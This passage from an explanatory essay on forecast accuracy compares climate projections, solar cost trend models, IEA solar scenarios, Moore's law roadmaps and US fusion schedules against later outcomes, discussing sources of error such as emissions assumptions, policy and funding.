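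The rise from 10 to 14 is weaker evidence for the physics than it looks, because the average skill score did not improve. Estimates of past forcing are also uncertain, which widens the confidence intervals and makes the second comparison easier to pass. The 17 projections are not independent either, since three came from a single Hansen model.

Some of the early successes also came from errors that cancelled out. Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing. Like several other 1970s projections, it ignored how the oceans delay the air's warming in response to CO2, which made the projected warming too fast. It also left out every other greenhouse gas, which made the warming too slow. Scientists could detect these errors only because they could estimate the forcing separately from the temperature.

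The assumptions about people were often poor. Most of the projections had CO2 rising faster than it did, in some cases twice as fast.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

In 1988 Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming was already under way. The projections in Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988), *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies*, featured prominently in the hearing. Emissions grew quickly in Scenario A and were cut drastically in Scenario C, with Scenario B between them. Hansen's group called B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

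By 2017, Scenario B had overestimated the warming since publication by about 54%. Critics blamed the model. According to Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?*, the climate scientist John Christy concluded only that the model was considerably more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real atmosphere.

Hausfather and colleagues found that forcing in Scenario B rose 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen's group assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, chemicals once common in fridges and spray cans. Governments had agreed to limit some halocarbons in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and they tightened the treaty several times after Hansen's paper came out, but nobody could have predicted those later changes from atmospheric physics.

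Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model still warmed about 21% too much for a given forcing. Part of that excess arose because the model's figures were for air temperature everywhere, whereas the observations used water temperature at sea, which rises more slowly. Correcting for this lowers a model's trend by about 7%, leaving an excess of around 13%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. Christy may still have been partly right, because Hansen's model would eventually have warmed by 4.2°C for doubled CO2, and the IPCC's best estimate is now 3°C. But the assumed emissions were the largest single cause of the error.

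The gap has since narrowed. Observed warming from 1984 to 2025 was 0.23°C a decade, according to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists update every year. Scenario A projected 0.35°C a decade, B 0.29°C and C 0.15°C, so B's rate was 26% too high over this longer period.

### How the sources of uncertainty change with lead time

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used 15 climate models and three emissions scenarios to divide the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts. Natural variability is the fluctuation that would occur even without outside influences such as greenhouse gas emissions. El Niño, for example, is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures for a year or so. Model uncertainty is the spread between models given the same emissions.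 Scenario uncertainty is the spread between the models' average results for different emissions scenarios, and reflects human choices. They measured each part as a variance (an average squared deviation) so that the three would add up to the total uncertainty.

Natural variability stays about the same size however far ahead one looks, while the other two parts grow. For ten-year average temperatures in particular regions, the balance shifts as follows:

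| Lead time | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| First decade | Natural variability, 40–60% of the total in most regions |
| Fourth decade | Model differences almost everywhere, over 70% near the poles |
| Ninth decade | Human choices in much of the world, but model differences near the poles |

Human choices add very little uncertainty to temperature projections for about the first 30 years. CO2 accumulates over decades and the oceans warm slowly, so even very different policies take a long time to produce different temperatures. The three scenarios, which began in 2000, gave nearly identical results until around 2025. Relative to the expected warming, total uncertainty in global temperature is smallest about 40 years ahead, when the warming has outgrown natural fluctuations but the scenarios have not yet moved far apart.

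Human decisions can affect technology forecasts sooner than they affect climate projections. If a firm cancels its hydrogen aircraft programme, the expected date of the first flight can change that week. Human choices can therefore be the main source of uncertainty in a technology date even at short lead times, when they hardly affect a climate projection.

The exact shares depend on the models and scenarios Hawkins and Sutton used. Their models left out some feedbacks, such as warmer soils releasing more CO2, and their calculation treated three scenarios as if they represented all the choices people might make. Hawkins and Sutton expected better data to change the numbers but not the overall pattern for the next few decades. Lehner, Deser and colleagues revisited the division in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020). They ran single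 models many times from slightly different starting states, which separates natural variability from differences between models more directly.

### High-emission scenarios and actual emissions

The best-known scenario of the past fifteen years is RCP8.5, named after its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. When researchers published it in 2011, global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade. In RCP8.5, CO2 emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Actual emissions have grown more slowly, reaching about 38 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels in 2025, compared with roughly 46 billion in the scenario. Total greenhouse gas emissions still reached a record over the decade to 2024, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), but there is evidence that growth in CO2 emissions is slowing.

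RCP8.5 stood at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without new climate policy (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*), and was never meant as the most likely outcome. Many people still presented it as "business as usual", partly because the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them communicated badly. Publishing scenarios without probabilities probably contributed, since readers who want a forecast will pick a scenario to treat as one. In 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues judged emissions that high implausible. President Trump then posted that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong, but a scenario can become implausible without any error in the physics.

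Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. In SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, people would emit about 7,600 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2024 to 2100, and warming would be over 4.6°C in 2100. The new High scenario has half those emissions and 3.3°C of warming. The scenario that extends current policies reaches 2.9°C, about 1.7°C less than SSP5-8.5. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of that difference to progress, such as cheap solar power, and the rest to SSP5-8.5 never having been likely. Nobody can check this split, because it depends on what would have happened without the progress.

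The lowest of the old scenarios also proved wrong. It assumed emissions would fall rapidly from 2020, which did not happen, and its replacement allows nearly three times as much CO2 from 2024 onwards.

With the extreme scenarios gone, uncertainty about the physics makes up a larger share of the total. The central estimates for 2100 now run from 1.6°C to 3.3°C across all seven scenarios, a span of 1.7°C. The 90% range within the High scenario alone, from 2.6°C to 4.4°C, is slightly wider, at 1.8°C.

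### Projections against temperatures through 2026

Research groups around the world run their models together every few years, which makes it possible to compare whole generations. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, a reposted essay by Hausfather, compares three of them with temperatures up to 2025, using a middling emissions scenario for each:

| Models run around | Warming since 1970, against observations | Average passes 1.5°C |
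|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About the same | About 2030 |
| 2011 | About 10% faster | About 2030 |
| 2020, all models | About 25% faster | About 2025 |
| 2020, without the most sensitive models | Similar | About 2030 |

The last column is the closest thing in climate science to a timeline forecast. The threshold refers to long-term warming, which the IPCC measures as a 20-year average relative to 1850–1900. Hausfather (2026) estimates in *The first month above 2C* that this average will reach 1.5°C between 2026 and 2029 if recent trends continue. If so, the models run around 2004 will have been right to within about four years, more than two decades ahead, partly because their scenario turned out to be reasonable.

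The match since 1970 is a less demanding test, because most of those years had already passed when the researchers ran the models. The older models look too cool in later years. For trends that start after about 2003, the world has warmed faster than in 95% of the 2004 runs. It has warmed by about 0.4°C a decade over the past 15 years, but that period began with a cool La Niña and ended soon after a warm El Niño. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* estimates the human-caused part at 0.27°C a decade.

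A record El Niño then made November 2026 the first month above 2°C in the European ERA5 dataset, at 2.05°C. That was 0.59°C above the long-term trend, so it is weak evidence of when the 20-year average will reach 2°C. Hausfather's extrapolations put that date between 2043 and 2047, depending on which recent rate of warming continues. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty, since temperature datasets can differ by 0.1°C, which is nearly four years of warming at the present human-caused rate.

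### How far the physics can be trusted

In 1979 a panel led by Jule Charney estimated that doubled CO2 would eventually warm the world by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. After four decades of research, the IPCC's likely range in 2021 was still 2.5°C to 4°C. Its range for the transient response, 1.2°C to 2.4°C, spans a factor of two, mostly because clouds and other feedbacks are hard to model.

Even that range may be too low. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues argue that natural variability held down warming between 1981 and 2014, the period earlier researchers had used to decide which models overestimated warming. They removed that variability and also tested the models against satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the planet. Their best estimate is 2.25°C, with a range of 1.9°C to 2.6°C,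 which would mean 25% more warming than the IPCC's figure implies for the same emissions. In *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, Aris (2026) quotes outside scientists who found the approach sound or plausible, although one, Drew Shindell, was not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good test of models. Gyuleva also wants confirmation from other evidence. Eos reports that the planet's energy imbalance is now almost double what models predicted, which is further evidence of a gap in the physics.

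Still, these are disagreements about one physical quantity, and more measurements should narrow them. Scientists can measure in a laboratory how CO2 absorbs heat, and they know that energy is conserved whatever governments decide. The engineer forecasting hydrogen flight has no tested equations for predicting a date from budgets, so they could not check a failed forecast by putting in the actual budgets, as Hausfather and colleagues did with forcings. Forecasters usually fit a trend to past data instead, such as the fall in solar panel prices as production grew.

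## Solar panels: cost trends with measured forecast errors

Solar panels have an unusually long price record, which shows an unusually steep decline. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and 82 cents in 2013. The decline was regular enough for forecasters to extrapolate, although no physical law required the price to fall that far. Researchers have measured how wrong such extrapolations tend to be by testing the same method on dozens of other technologies.

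### Two trend laws

One common rule is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Forecasters call this a Moore-type law, after Gordon Moore's prediction about chip density. A panel that costs $1 today and gets 10% cheaper every year will cost 35 cents in ten years.

The other rule, Wright's law, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. If x is the total number of units ever made, then

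cost = a·x^(−b),

and the fall per doubling, known as the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, estimate a learning rate of about 34% for the installed cost of large solar farms, which makes b about 0.6.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as production grows by a constant percentage each year. If cumulative production rises by 26% a year, it doubles every three years, and a 34% learning rate then means that costs fall by 13% a year. Production of most technologies has grown roughly exponentially for long periods, so it is hard to tell the laws apart using past data. Béla Nagy and colleagues compared six such formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) and found that Wright's law predicted costs slightly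 better than Moore's. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), François Lafond and colleagues found that when one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

Wright's law and a Moore-type law give different dates if the pace of production changes. The world had 2,393 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity at the end of 2025, including 511 GW added that year. Under Wright's law, the cost of a solar farm should fall by about a third by the time capacity doubles, which would take less than five years at 511 GW a year and nearly 27 years at 90 GW a year. A Moore-type law gives the same date at either pace.

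How much solar capacity people install depends heavily on policy. Germany created much of the early market by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and China later supported both factories and solar farms. In 2025 the United States restricted its tax credits for clean energy, and China replaced guaranteed prices with market ones. A Wright's law forecast is therefore conditional on an assumption about future production. When Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) estimated the cost of replacing fossil fuels, they assumed three scenarios for how fast the world would switch and put probabilities only on the costs within each.

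Wright's law also doesn't establish cause and effect. Production may lower costs through practice and larger factories, but people also buy more when costs fall. Dardour and colleagues include both effects in their model, in which a 1% fall in cost raises annual installations by about 1.3%. A learning rate fitted to past data may include some of the effect of cost on demand, as well as improvements from laboratory research that would have happened anyway. If a government buys ten times as many panels to cut costs, they could therefore fall less than it expects, for much the same reason Lucas gave in his critique of economic policy.

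The learning rate also depends on whose production and costs the forecaster counts. Dardour and colleagues estimate learning rates of 15% for Brazil, 22% for China and 49% for Europe. Europe's figure is presumably high partly because its buyers benefited from Chinese factories whose output mostly went elsewhere. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 paper on machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that defensible choices about which experience to count, a form of model uncertainty, can lead to very different cost projections even with the same assumed learning rate.

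### Farmer and Lafond's error formula

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used the Moore-type law, which needs no forecast of production. Forecasters usually apply this law by drawing a straight line through the logarithm of past costs and extending it. This method treats any departure from the line as temporary, so if a silicon shortage pushes panel prices above the line, the forecaster expects them to drop back at once.

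Farmer and Lafond assumed instead that shocks last. In their model, each year's log cost equals the previous year's, plus a constant drift, plus a random shock. This is a random walk with drift. The forecaster starts from the latest price and extends the average past rate of change. If s is the typical size of the yearly shocks (their standard deviation), m the number of years of data and t the lead time in years, the variance of the error in log cost is roughly

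s²(t + t²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds s² to the variance, so t years add s²t. The second comes from estimating the drift from limited data. An average over m years has a variance of s²/m, and the effect of an error in the yearly rate grows in proportion to the lead time t, so this term is s²t²/m. With 33 years of data and a lead time of ten years, the two terms are 10s² and about 3s². With only five years of data, they are 10s² and 20s², so most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the trend.

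For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of about −10% a year and s = 0.15. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.54. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, or 1.06 in log cost, which is a factor of about 2.9. A panel that costs $1 today should cost about 37 cents in ten years, with a 95% range from 13 cents to $1.07.

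The same error can be expressed in years, as uncertainty about when the price will reach a given level. Suppose the milestone is a price of 37 cents and the median forecast date is ten years away. If log cost falls by 0.10 a year, one standard deviation of error, 0.54 in log cost, equals 5.4 years. Even with 33 years of data on a steadily improving technology, a forecaster can't reliably predict the year.

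### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond ran a backtest to find out whether real errors were this large. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, hard disks, plastics, milk and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they went back to every possible past year, estimated the drift and the size of the shocks from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the costs that followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with actual costs.

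The errors grew with lead time in about the way the formula predicts, but they were too large. The average squared error was about twice what the formula allows, and Farmer and Lafond firmly rejected the simple version. Shocks tend to persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. They added a parameter for this persistence and set it to 0.63, which means that 63% of one year's shock carries over into the next year's change. The distribution of errors then matched the model's. For the solar example, persistence widens the range considerably:

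| Ten-year solar forecast | Simple formula | With persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of log cost | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 95% range for cost | Factor of 2.9 either way | Factor of 4.2 either way |
| One standard deviation in the date | About 5 years | About 7 years |

This is good evidence that the method is calibrated, though weaker than it first looks. Farmer and Lafond chose a persistence value of 0.63 to match the errors in the same data they then used to test it. Estimating persistence directly from each cost record gave an average of about 0.25, which did not fit the errors. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily, since forecasts made in 1990 and 1991, for example, share most of their data. Farmer and Lafond had to use simulations to allow for this. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies were chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book,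 so it ends before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the raw materials.

### The solar forecast and prices since 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied the version with persistent shocks to solar panels, starting from the 2013 price. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, and put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at 5%.

For 2025, their settings give a median of about 34 cents a watt in 2025 money and a 95% range from 7 cents to $1.70. Dardour and colleagues report average prices in Europe that year of 15 cents for high-efficiency panels and 27 cents for two-sided ones, which now dominate the market. These prices come from a different series than the one Farmer and Lafond used, but both are well within the forecast range and below the median by about one standard deviation at most. However, prices were unlikely to fall outside a range whose top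 is about 25 times its bottom.

Panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies had built too many factories and were selling panels for little more than they cost to make. By 2025 some were selling at a loss. The Chinese government then stepped in to curb production, and in April 2026 it ended a tax refund on exported panels. Prices had already risen by 5% to 14% in the first quarter of that year. A forecaster who fitted a trend to 2022–2024 alone would have wrongly attributed the fall in prices to technical progress.

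Complete solar farms have also become much cheaper, though panels are now a minor part of their cost:

| Large solar farms, world average, in 2025 dollars | 2010 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed cost per kilowatt | $5,399 | $667 | −88% |
| Cost of electricity per megawatt-hour | $408 | $44 | −89% |

The installed cost fell by 6% in 2025, but the electricity cost did not change, partly because borrowing had become more expensive. Anyone forecasting when solar power will undercut gas therefore needs to predict interest rates as well as panel prices. Dardour and colleagues expect installed costs to fall much more slowly than before, to $407 per kilowatt in 2030 and $351 in 2035, and describe these figures as "indicative, rather than predictive".

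### Experts against trend models

Governments and companies often ask experts for forecasts instead. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took surveys in which experts had given ranges for the future costs of six energy technologies, and made their own forecasts using only data available at the time. For these they used four trend models, some based on Wright's law and the others on a Moore-type law. They compared all the forecasts with costs in 2019, at lead times of up to ten years.

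The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC, an institute involved in the study, reports in its summary, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts seem to have been overconfident. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

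Both approaches underestimated progress, with median forecasts of 2019 costs too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which would also explain why the errors were in the same direction. Because the six technologies are related and the comparison covers one unusual decade, the results are closer to one test than to six independent ones. The researchers warn against concluding that models are usually more accurate than experts.

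Forecasters should not lower every cost forecast, because in Farmer and Lafond's backtest, progress at lead times beyond 11 years tended to be slightly slower than the trend predicted. The bias in Meng's study may be specific to clean energy in the 2010s, although *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 paper, notes recent findings that many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

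### The International Energy Agency's solar scenarios

The best-known underestimates of solar power come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes the annual *World Energy Outlook*. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that in the main scenario of the 2018 edition, annual solar installations declined steadily to 90 GW by 2035. The 511 GW installed in 2025 was more than five times the level projected for 2035.

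A widely shared graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra shows that successive editions projected roughly flat installations from their publication dates, while actual installations kept climbing. The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey wrote in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the graph was puzzling to people who know how mass-produced technologies develop. A later study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine described, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that most projections of solar growth were far too low.

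The agency replies that it was not forecasting. Its main scenario, once called New Policies and now Stated Policies, assumes that governments do roughly what they have already announced. The 2025 edition offers several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reports that in 2015 the agency's director, Fatih Birol, also defended its record by saying that its projections for hydropower and wind had been "on the dot" and that solar supplied only 0.1% of the world's energy.

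The first reply is partly right. Climate scientists make the same distinction, and governments did adopt stronger policies after 2018, so the scenario's condition did not hold. But this can't explain the whole error. *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (pv magazine, 2015) reported that the Energy Watch Group, a campaigning network, had pointed out that solar costs had already reached the levels the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040. Those figures were wrong even without new policies. The IEA also publishes a separate renewables outlook that it does call a forecast. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, found that the growth predicted in that outlook had risen by 76% in two years, though new policies explain part of that increase.

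A fair test would run the old model with the policies governments actually adopted and compare its results with actual installations, as Hausfather and colleagues did with climate forcing. Outsiders have not been able to do this. A critic quoted in pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complained that the agency blamed every error on the scenario being "not a forecast" while refusing to show how its model worked. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the error came from policy and how much from the model. Birol's other defence has also proved weak, because a source that supplies 0.1% of energy and grows by 40% a year does not stay small for long.

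People who extended the growth trend made the opposite mistake. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing by 42.5% a year, as it had for three decades, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. This was an extrapolation without error estimates, and it will be badly wrong. The capacity installed by the end of 2025 can supply only about 5% of the world's energy, even counting all the fuel it saves, and capacity grew by 27% that year. Panel costs stayed within their forecast range over the same period. Installations are harder to predict because they also depend on grid connections, permits and local politics.

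In the IEA's 2025 scenarios, the world adds an average of 540 to 650 GW of solar capacity a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency counts capacity somewhat differently from Dardour and colleagues. The lower figure again keeps annual additions flat at the latest year's level. PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* explains that it comes from a scenario that counts only policies already in place. Growth in annual installations slowed to 4% in 2025, so a flat forecast may finally turn out to be about right.

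### Technologies without a price trend

Solar panels suit this method unusually well. Factories make them in large numbers to similar designs, and price per watt measures much the same thing now as it did in 1980. Thousands of buyers and many manufacturers influence the price, so a single cancelled project hardly affects it. The 33 years of data keep the uncertainty about the trend small, and data on the other 52 technologies show how often such trends change.

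But Farmer and Lafond kept those technologies because their costs had fallen. They dropped 13 of the original 66, including crude oil, sugar and nuclear electricity, because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster at the start of a record can't know which technologies will improve. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar cells both appeared in the late 1950s, but nuclear electricity later became two or three times more expensive while solar panels became over 2,000 times cheaper. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

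The risk that a technology's costs will fail to fall is probably higher than one in five, even though some of the 13 may have been improving, with records too short or noisy to show it. The researchers could only use technologies with recorded prices, and a product that never reached the market usually has none. The measured errors are therefore a fair guide for a technology that has already been getting cheaper for years, but too optimistic for one picked from a list of promising inventions.

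*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 paper, describes a method for forecasting the costs of new technologies that lack data. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site, which they can judge better than future costs. Researchers then assign the technology the range of learning rates seen in similar products. When the method's developers tested it on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. People went on to build all three technologies in quantity, so the test has the same selection problem.

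Cost trends alone cannot date a milestone that has no price. For example, nobody has sold a ticket for a scheduled flight powered only by hydrogen, so a forecaster has no price series to extend. The forecaster could forecast the cost of fuel cells or hydrogen tanks, which do have prices, but would still have to guess how cheap they must become before an airline orders the aircraft, and how long a regulator will then take to approve it.

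## Moore's law and fusion power: schedules that depended on spending

Companies and governments publish dates for products they plan to build, even when they have no price trend to extend. Meeting these dates depends on continued spending. Chip makers increased their spending for half a century and kept roughly to their schedule. The US government drew up a schedule for fusion power in 1976, then spent less than a third of what the main version required.

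### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In the early 1960s, the number of components on the most economical computer chips roughly doubled every year. Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, expected this to continue for at least ten years in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), which would take the number from about 64 to 65,000 by 1975. According to EEJournal, he had only five data points.

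The industry managed nine doublings in those ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. That implies about 33,000 components in 1975, half of what Moore had forecast. At the same pace, the industry would have reached 65,000 in 1976, only about a year late, because a quantity growing this fast can make up a large shortfall quickly.

By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded, and had newer data that included microprocessors, whose components were less dense than those of memory chips. He slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the history of the forecast.

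This second forecast held up well. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000 transistors. Doubling that every two years gives 122 billion by 2022, and Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released that year, had 80 billion. After 44 years, the industry was a little over a year behind. But the H100 is about 25 times larger than the 8086. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.6 years, and larger chips accounted for the rest of the growth. The H100 is also expensive, whereas Moore's original forecast was about chips with the lowest cost per component.

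### How roadmaps turned the forecast into a target

To make smaller transistors, a chip maker needs new chemicals, measuring tools, design software and machines to print the circuits. Different suppliers make these products, which take years to develop and are not much use without one another. A supplier that finishes three years before the rest has spent its money too soon, and one that finishes late may lose its customers.

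In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association began organising shared roadmaps to deal with this problem. Engineers from across the industry used the historical trend to set the size of circuit features for each future generation, up to 15 years ahead. They then worked out what each size would require of every tool and material. In later editions they coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it, so that suppliers and universities could see where research was most urgent. A supplier could invest in a tool for a particular year because it expected the other suppliers to be ready too, and chip makers could plan factories on the same assumption. Sales of the new chips helped pay for the next generation.

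In 1996 Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies all knew they would fall behind if they didn't follow it. But it was not quite a self-consistent forecast in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. Companies tried to beat the published dates, since a company that only met them could expect to tie with its rivals. The 1994 roadmap scheduled features of 180 nanometres (billionths of a metre) for 2001 and 130 nanometres for 2004, and the leading chip makers reached them in about 1999 and 2001.

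Agreeing on a target did not always make it achievable. The 2001 roadmap projected that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010. Most processors still ran below 4 gigahertz in 2010, because chips got too hot at higher speeds.

### The cost of staying on schedule

Each doubling also required more research than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If progress is proportional to research effort, a workforce the size of the early 1970s one would need about 36 years for a doubling that now takes two.

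A forecaster who extended Moore's law in 1975 was also assuming, perhaps without realising it, that companies would keep increasing their research budgets. They could afford to because the market for chips grew so much. The two-year doubling stayed regular because rising research effort offset the rising difficulty, so it depended on spending as well as on the physical properties of silicon.

More than 20 companies made the most advanced chips in 2001, but by the mid-2010s only a handful could afford to, and they had less need for a shared public plan. The last edition of the international roadmap, published in 2016, projected that shrinking transistors would no longer be economical after 2021. The engineering society IEEE has since published a broader successor.

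Whether Moore's law still holds depends on what counts as a chip. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025. By its own figures, transistor density is at least 15% higher than in the generation from two years earlier, far short of a doubling. But Nvidia now joins several pieces of silicon in one package. Its 2026 AI processor, Rubin, has about 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times as many as the H100 had four years earlier. If the whole package counts as one chip, the number of transistors is still doubling about every two years.

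### Five budgets and five dates for fusion

A fusion reactor would generate electricity from the energy released when light atomic nuclei join, the same process that powers the Sun. The fuel has to be so hot that no solid container can hold it. The most developed design, the tokamak, confines it in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field.

In 1976 American officials published a detailed schedule for building a demonstration reactor, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976). They separated what they called technical variables, such as the results of experiments, from policy variables, such as funding. Since other people would decide the funding, they gave five different paths, which they called Logics. Each worked like a climate scenario, with assumed spending as the input and a date as the output:

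| Path | Demonstration reactor starts | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I: research at an arbitrary level | Might never happen | No total given |
| II: moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The slower paths II and III would have cost slightly more in total than path IV, because the government would have paid for laboratories and staff for more years. The paths differed most in their annual cost. Path IV required over $1.3 billion in its most expensive year, while path II never required more than $0.9 billion.

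The planners expected the date to depend on technical results as well as money. With the budget fixed at the aggressive level, they expected a tokamak demonstration reactor in 1995 if the early results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. Technical uncertainty could thus move the date by ten years, compared with the 15 years between the fastest path and path II.

Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for the US Congress, lists what Congress actually provided. After conversion to 1978 dollars, the figures compare with the plan as follows:

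| Budget year | Path II, $ million | Path III, $ million | Actual, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 231 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 168 |
| Total, 1978–1998 | 10,900 | 15,500 | 4,500 |

Spending began slightly above the moderate path but was well below it by 1982. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set 2000 as the target for a demonstration reactor, then did not provide the money. In 1990 an expert panel set a new target of 2025. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, recounts that the panel assumed the annual budget would nearly double to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year and soon told officials to stop working to a schedule.

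### Was money the only problem?

A popular explanation is that fusion would have arrived on time if politicians had funded it. The Daily Kos blog post *1978 Proposal for fusion energy funding vs. actual* (2013) makes this case from the 1976 funding chart and blames conservative policies going back to Ronald Reagan's presidency. HuffPost gives a similar account.

Reagan is only partly to blame. According to Rowberg, the government chose a slower and cheaper path in 1976, before Reagan took office. In his first budget, Reagan requested $460 million for fusion, up from $396 million in the previous budget. The steep cuts began only in the mid-1980s, and Congress made another large cut in 1996.

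The larger claim cannot be tested directly because, as with the Imperial College projections, its condition was never met. The absence of a reactor in 1998 therefore neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. Path I, under which a reactor might never be built, best fits what happened, but almost any outcome would have been consistent with it.

Indirect evidence suggests that fusion would have been late even with the money. In 1974 officials moved the expected date of a demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, although the annual budget had just risen from $40 million to $57 million and would reach $105 million the next year. The government did pay for one major machine in the plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, and researchers hoped that it would release as much fusion energy as it took to heat the fuel. No tokamak had done this by 2000, when the record was about 60%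 of the heating energy.

The forecast for another well-funded project is easier to score. Dean wrote in 2004 that the National Ignition Facility, a multi-billion-dollar laser laboratory in California, aimed to ignite a pellet of fusion fuel around 2010. The laboratory opened in 2009 and achieved ignition in December 2022. Counting from 2004, ignition took about three times as long as planned, even though the government had paid for the laser.

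The Energy Research and Development Administration estimated in 1976 that the United States did about a third of the world's fusion research, measured in years of work. If that share held, the world spent roughly $14 billion in 1978 dollars between 1978 and 1998. That is close to the cost of the aggressive path, yet no country built a demonstration reactor. This makes explanations that rely on American budgets alone less convincing, though the evidence is weak because wages differ between countries and several governments built similar machines instead of following one plan.

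Stephen Dean chaired the committee that planned the 1976 schedule and later ran an organisation that promotes fusion. He argues that if the government had built the reactor proposed for the early 1990s, a tokamak would probably have achieved ignition by 2004. His account supports the case for more funding, and he may be right, but nobody can check because the reactor was not built.

### ITER's slipping schedule

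ITER, an international tokamak in southern France, shows that a fusion project can run many years late even when governments have committed the money. The European Union, the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea signed the agreement to build it in 2006 and expected to start it up in 2016. They moved that date to 2019, and then to 2025. In 2024 the project's managers proposed to begin research in 2034, which left the start ten years away, as it had been in 2006.

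The comparison is a little unfair, because the managers now plan to start with a more complete machine instead of running a brief early test. But the date for using the fuel mixture a power plant would need has also slipped, from 2027 in the 2010 schedule to 2039.

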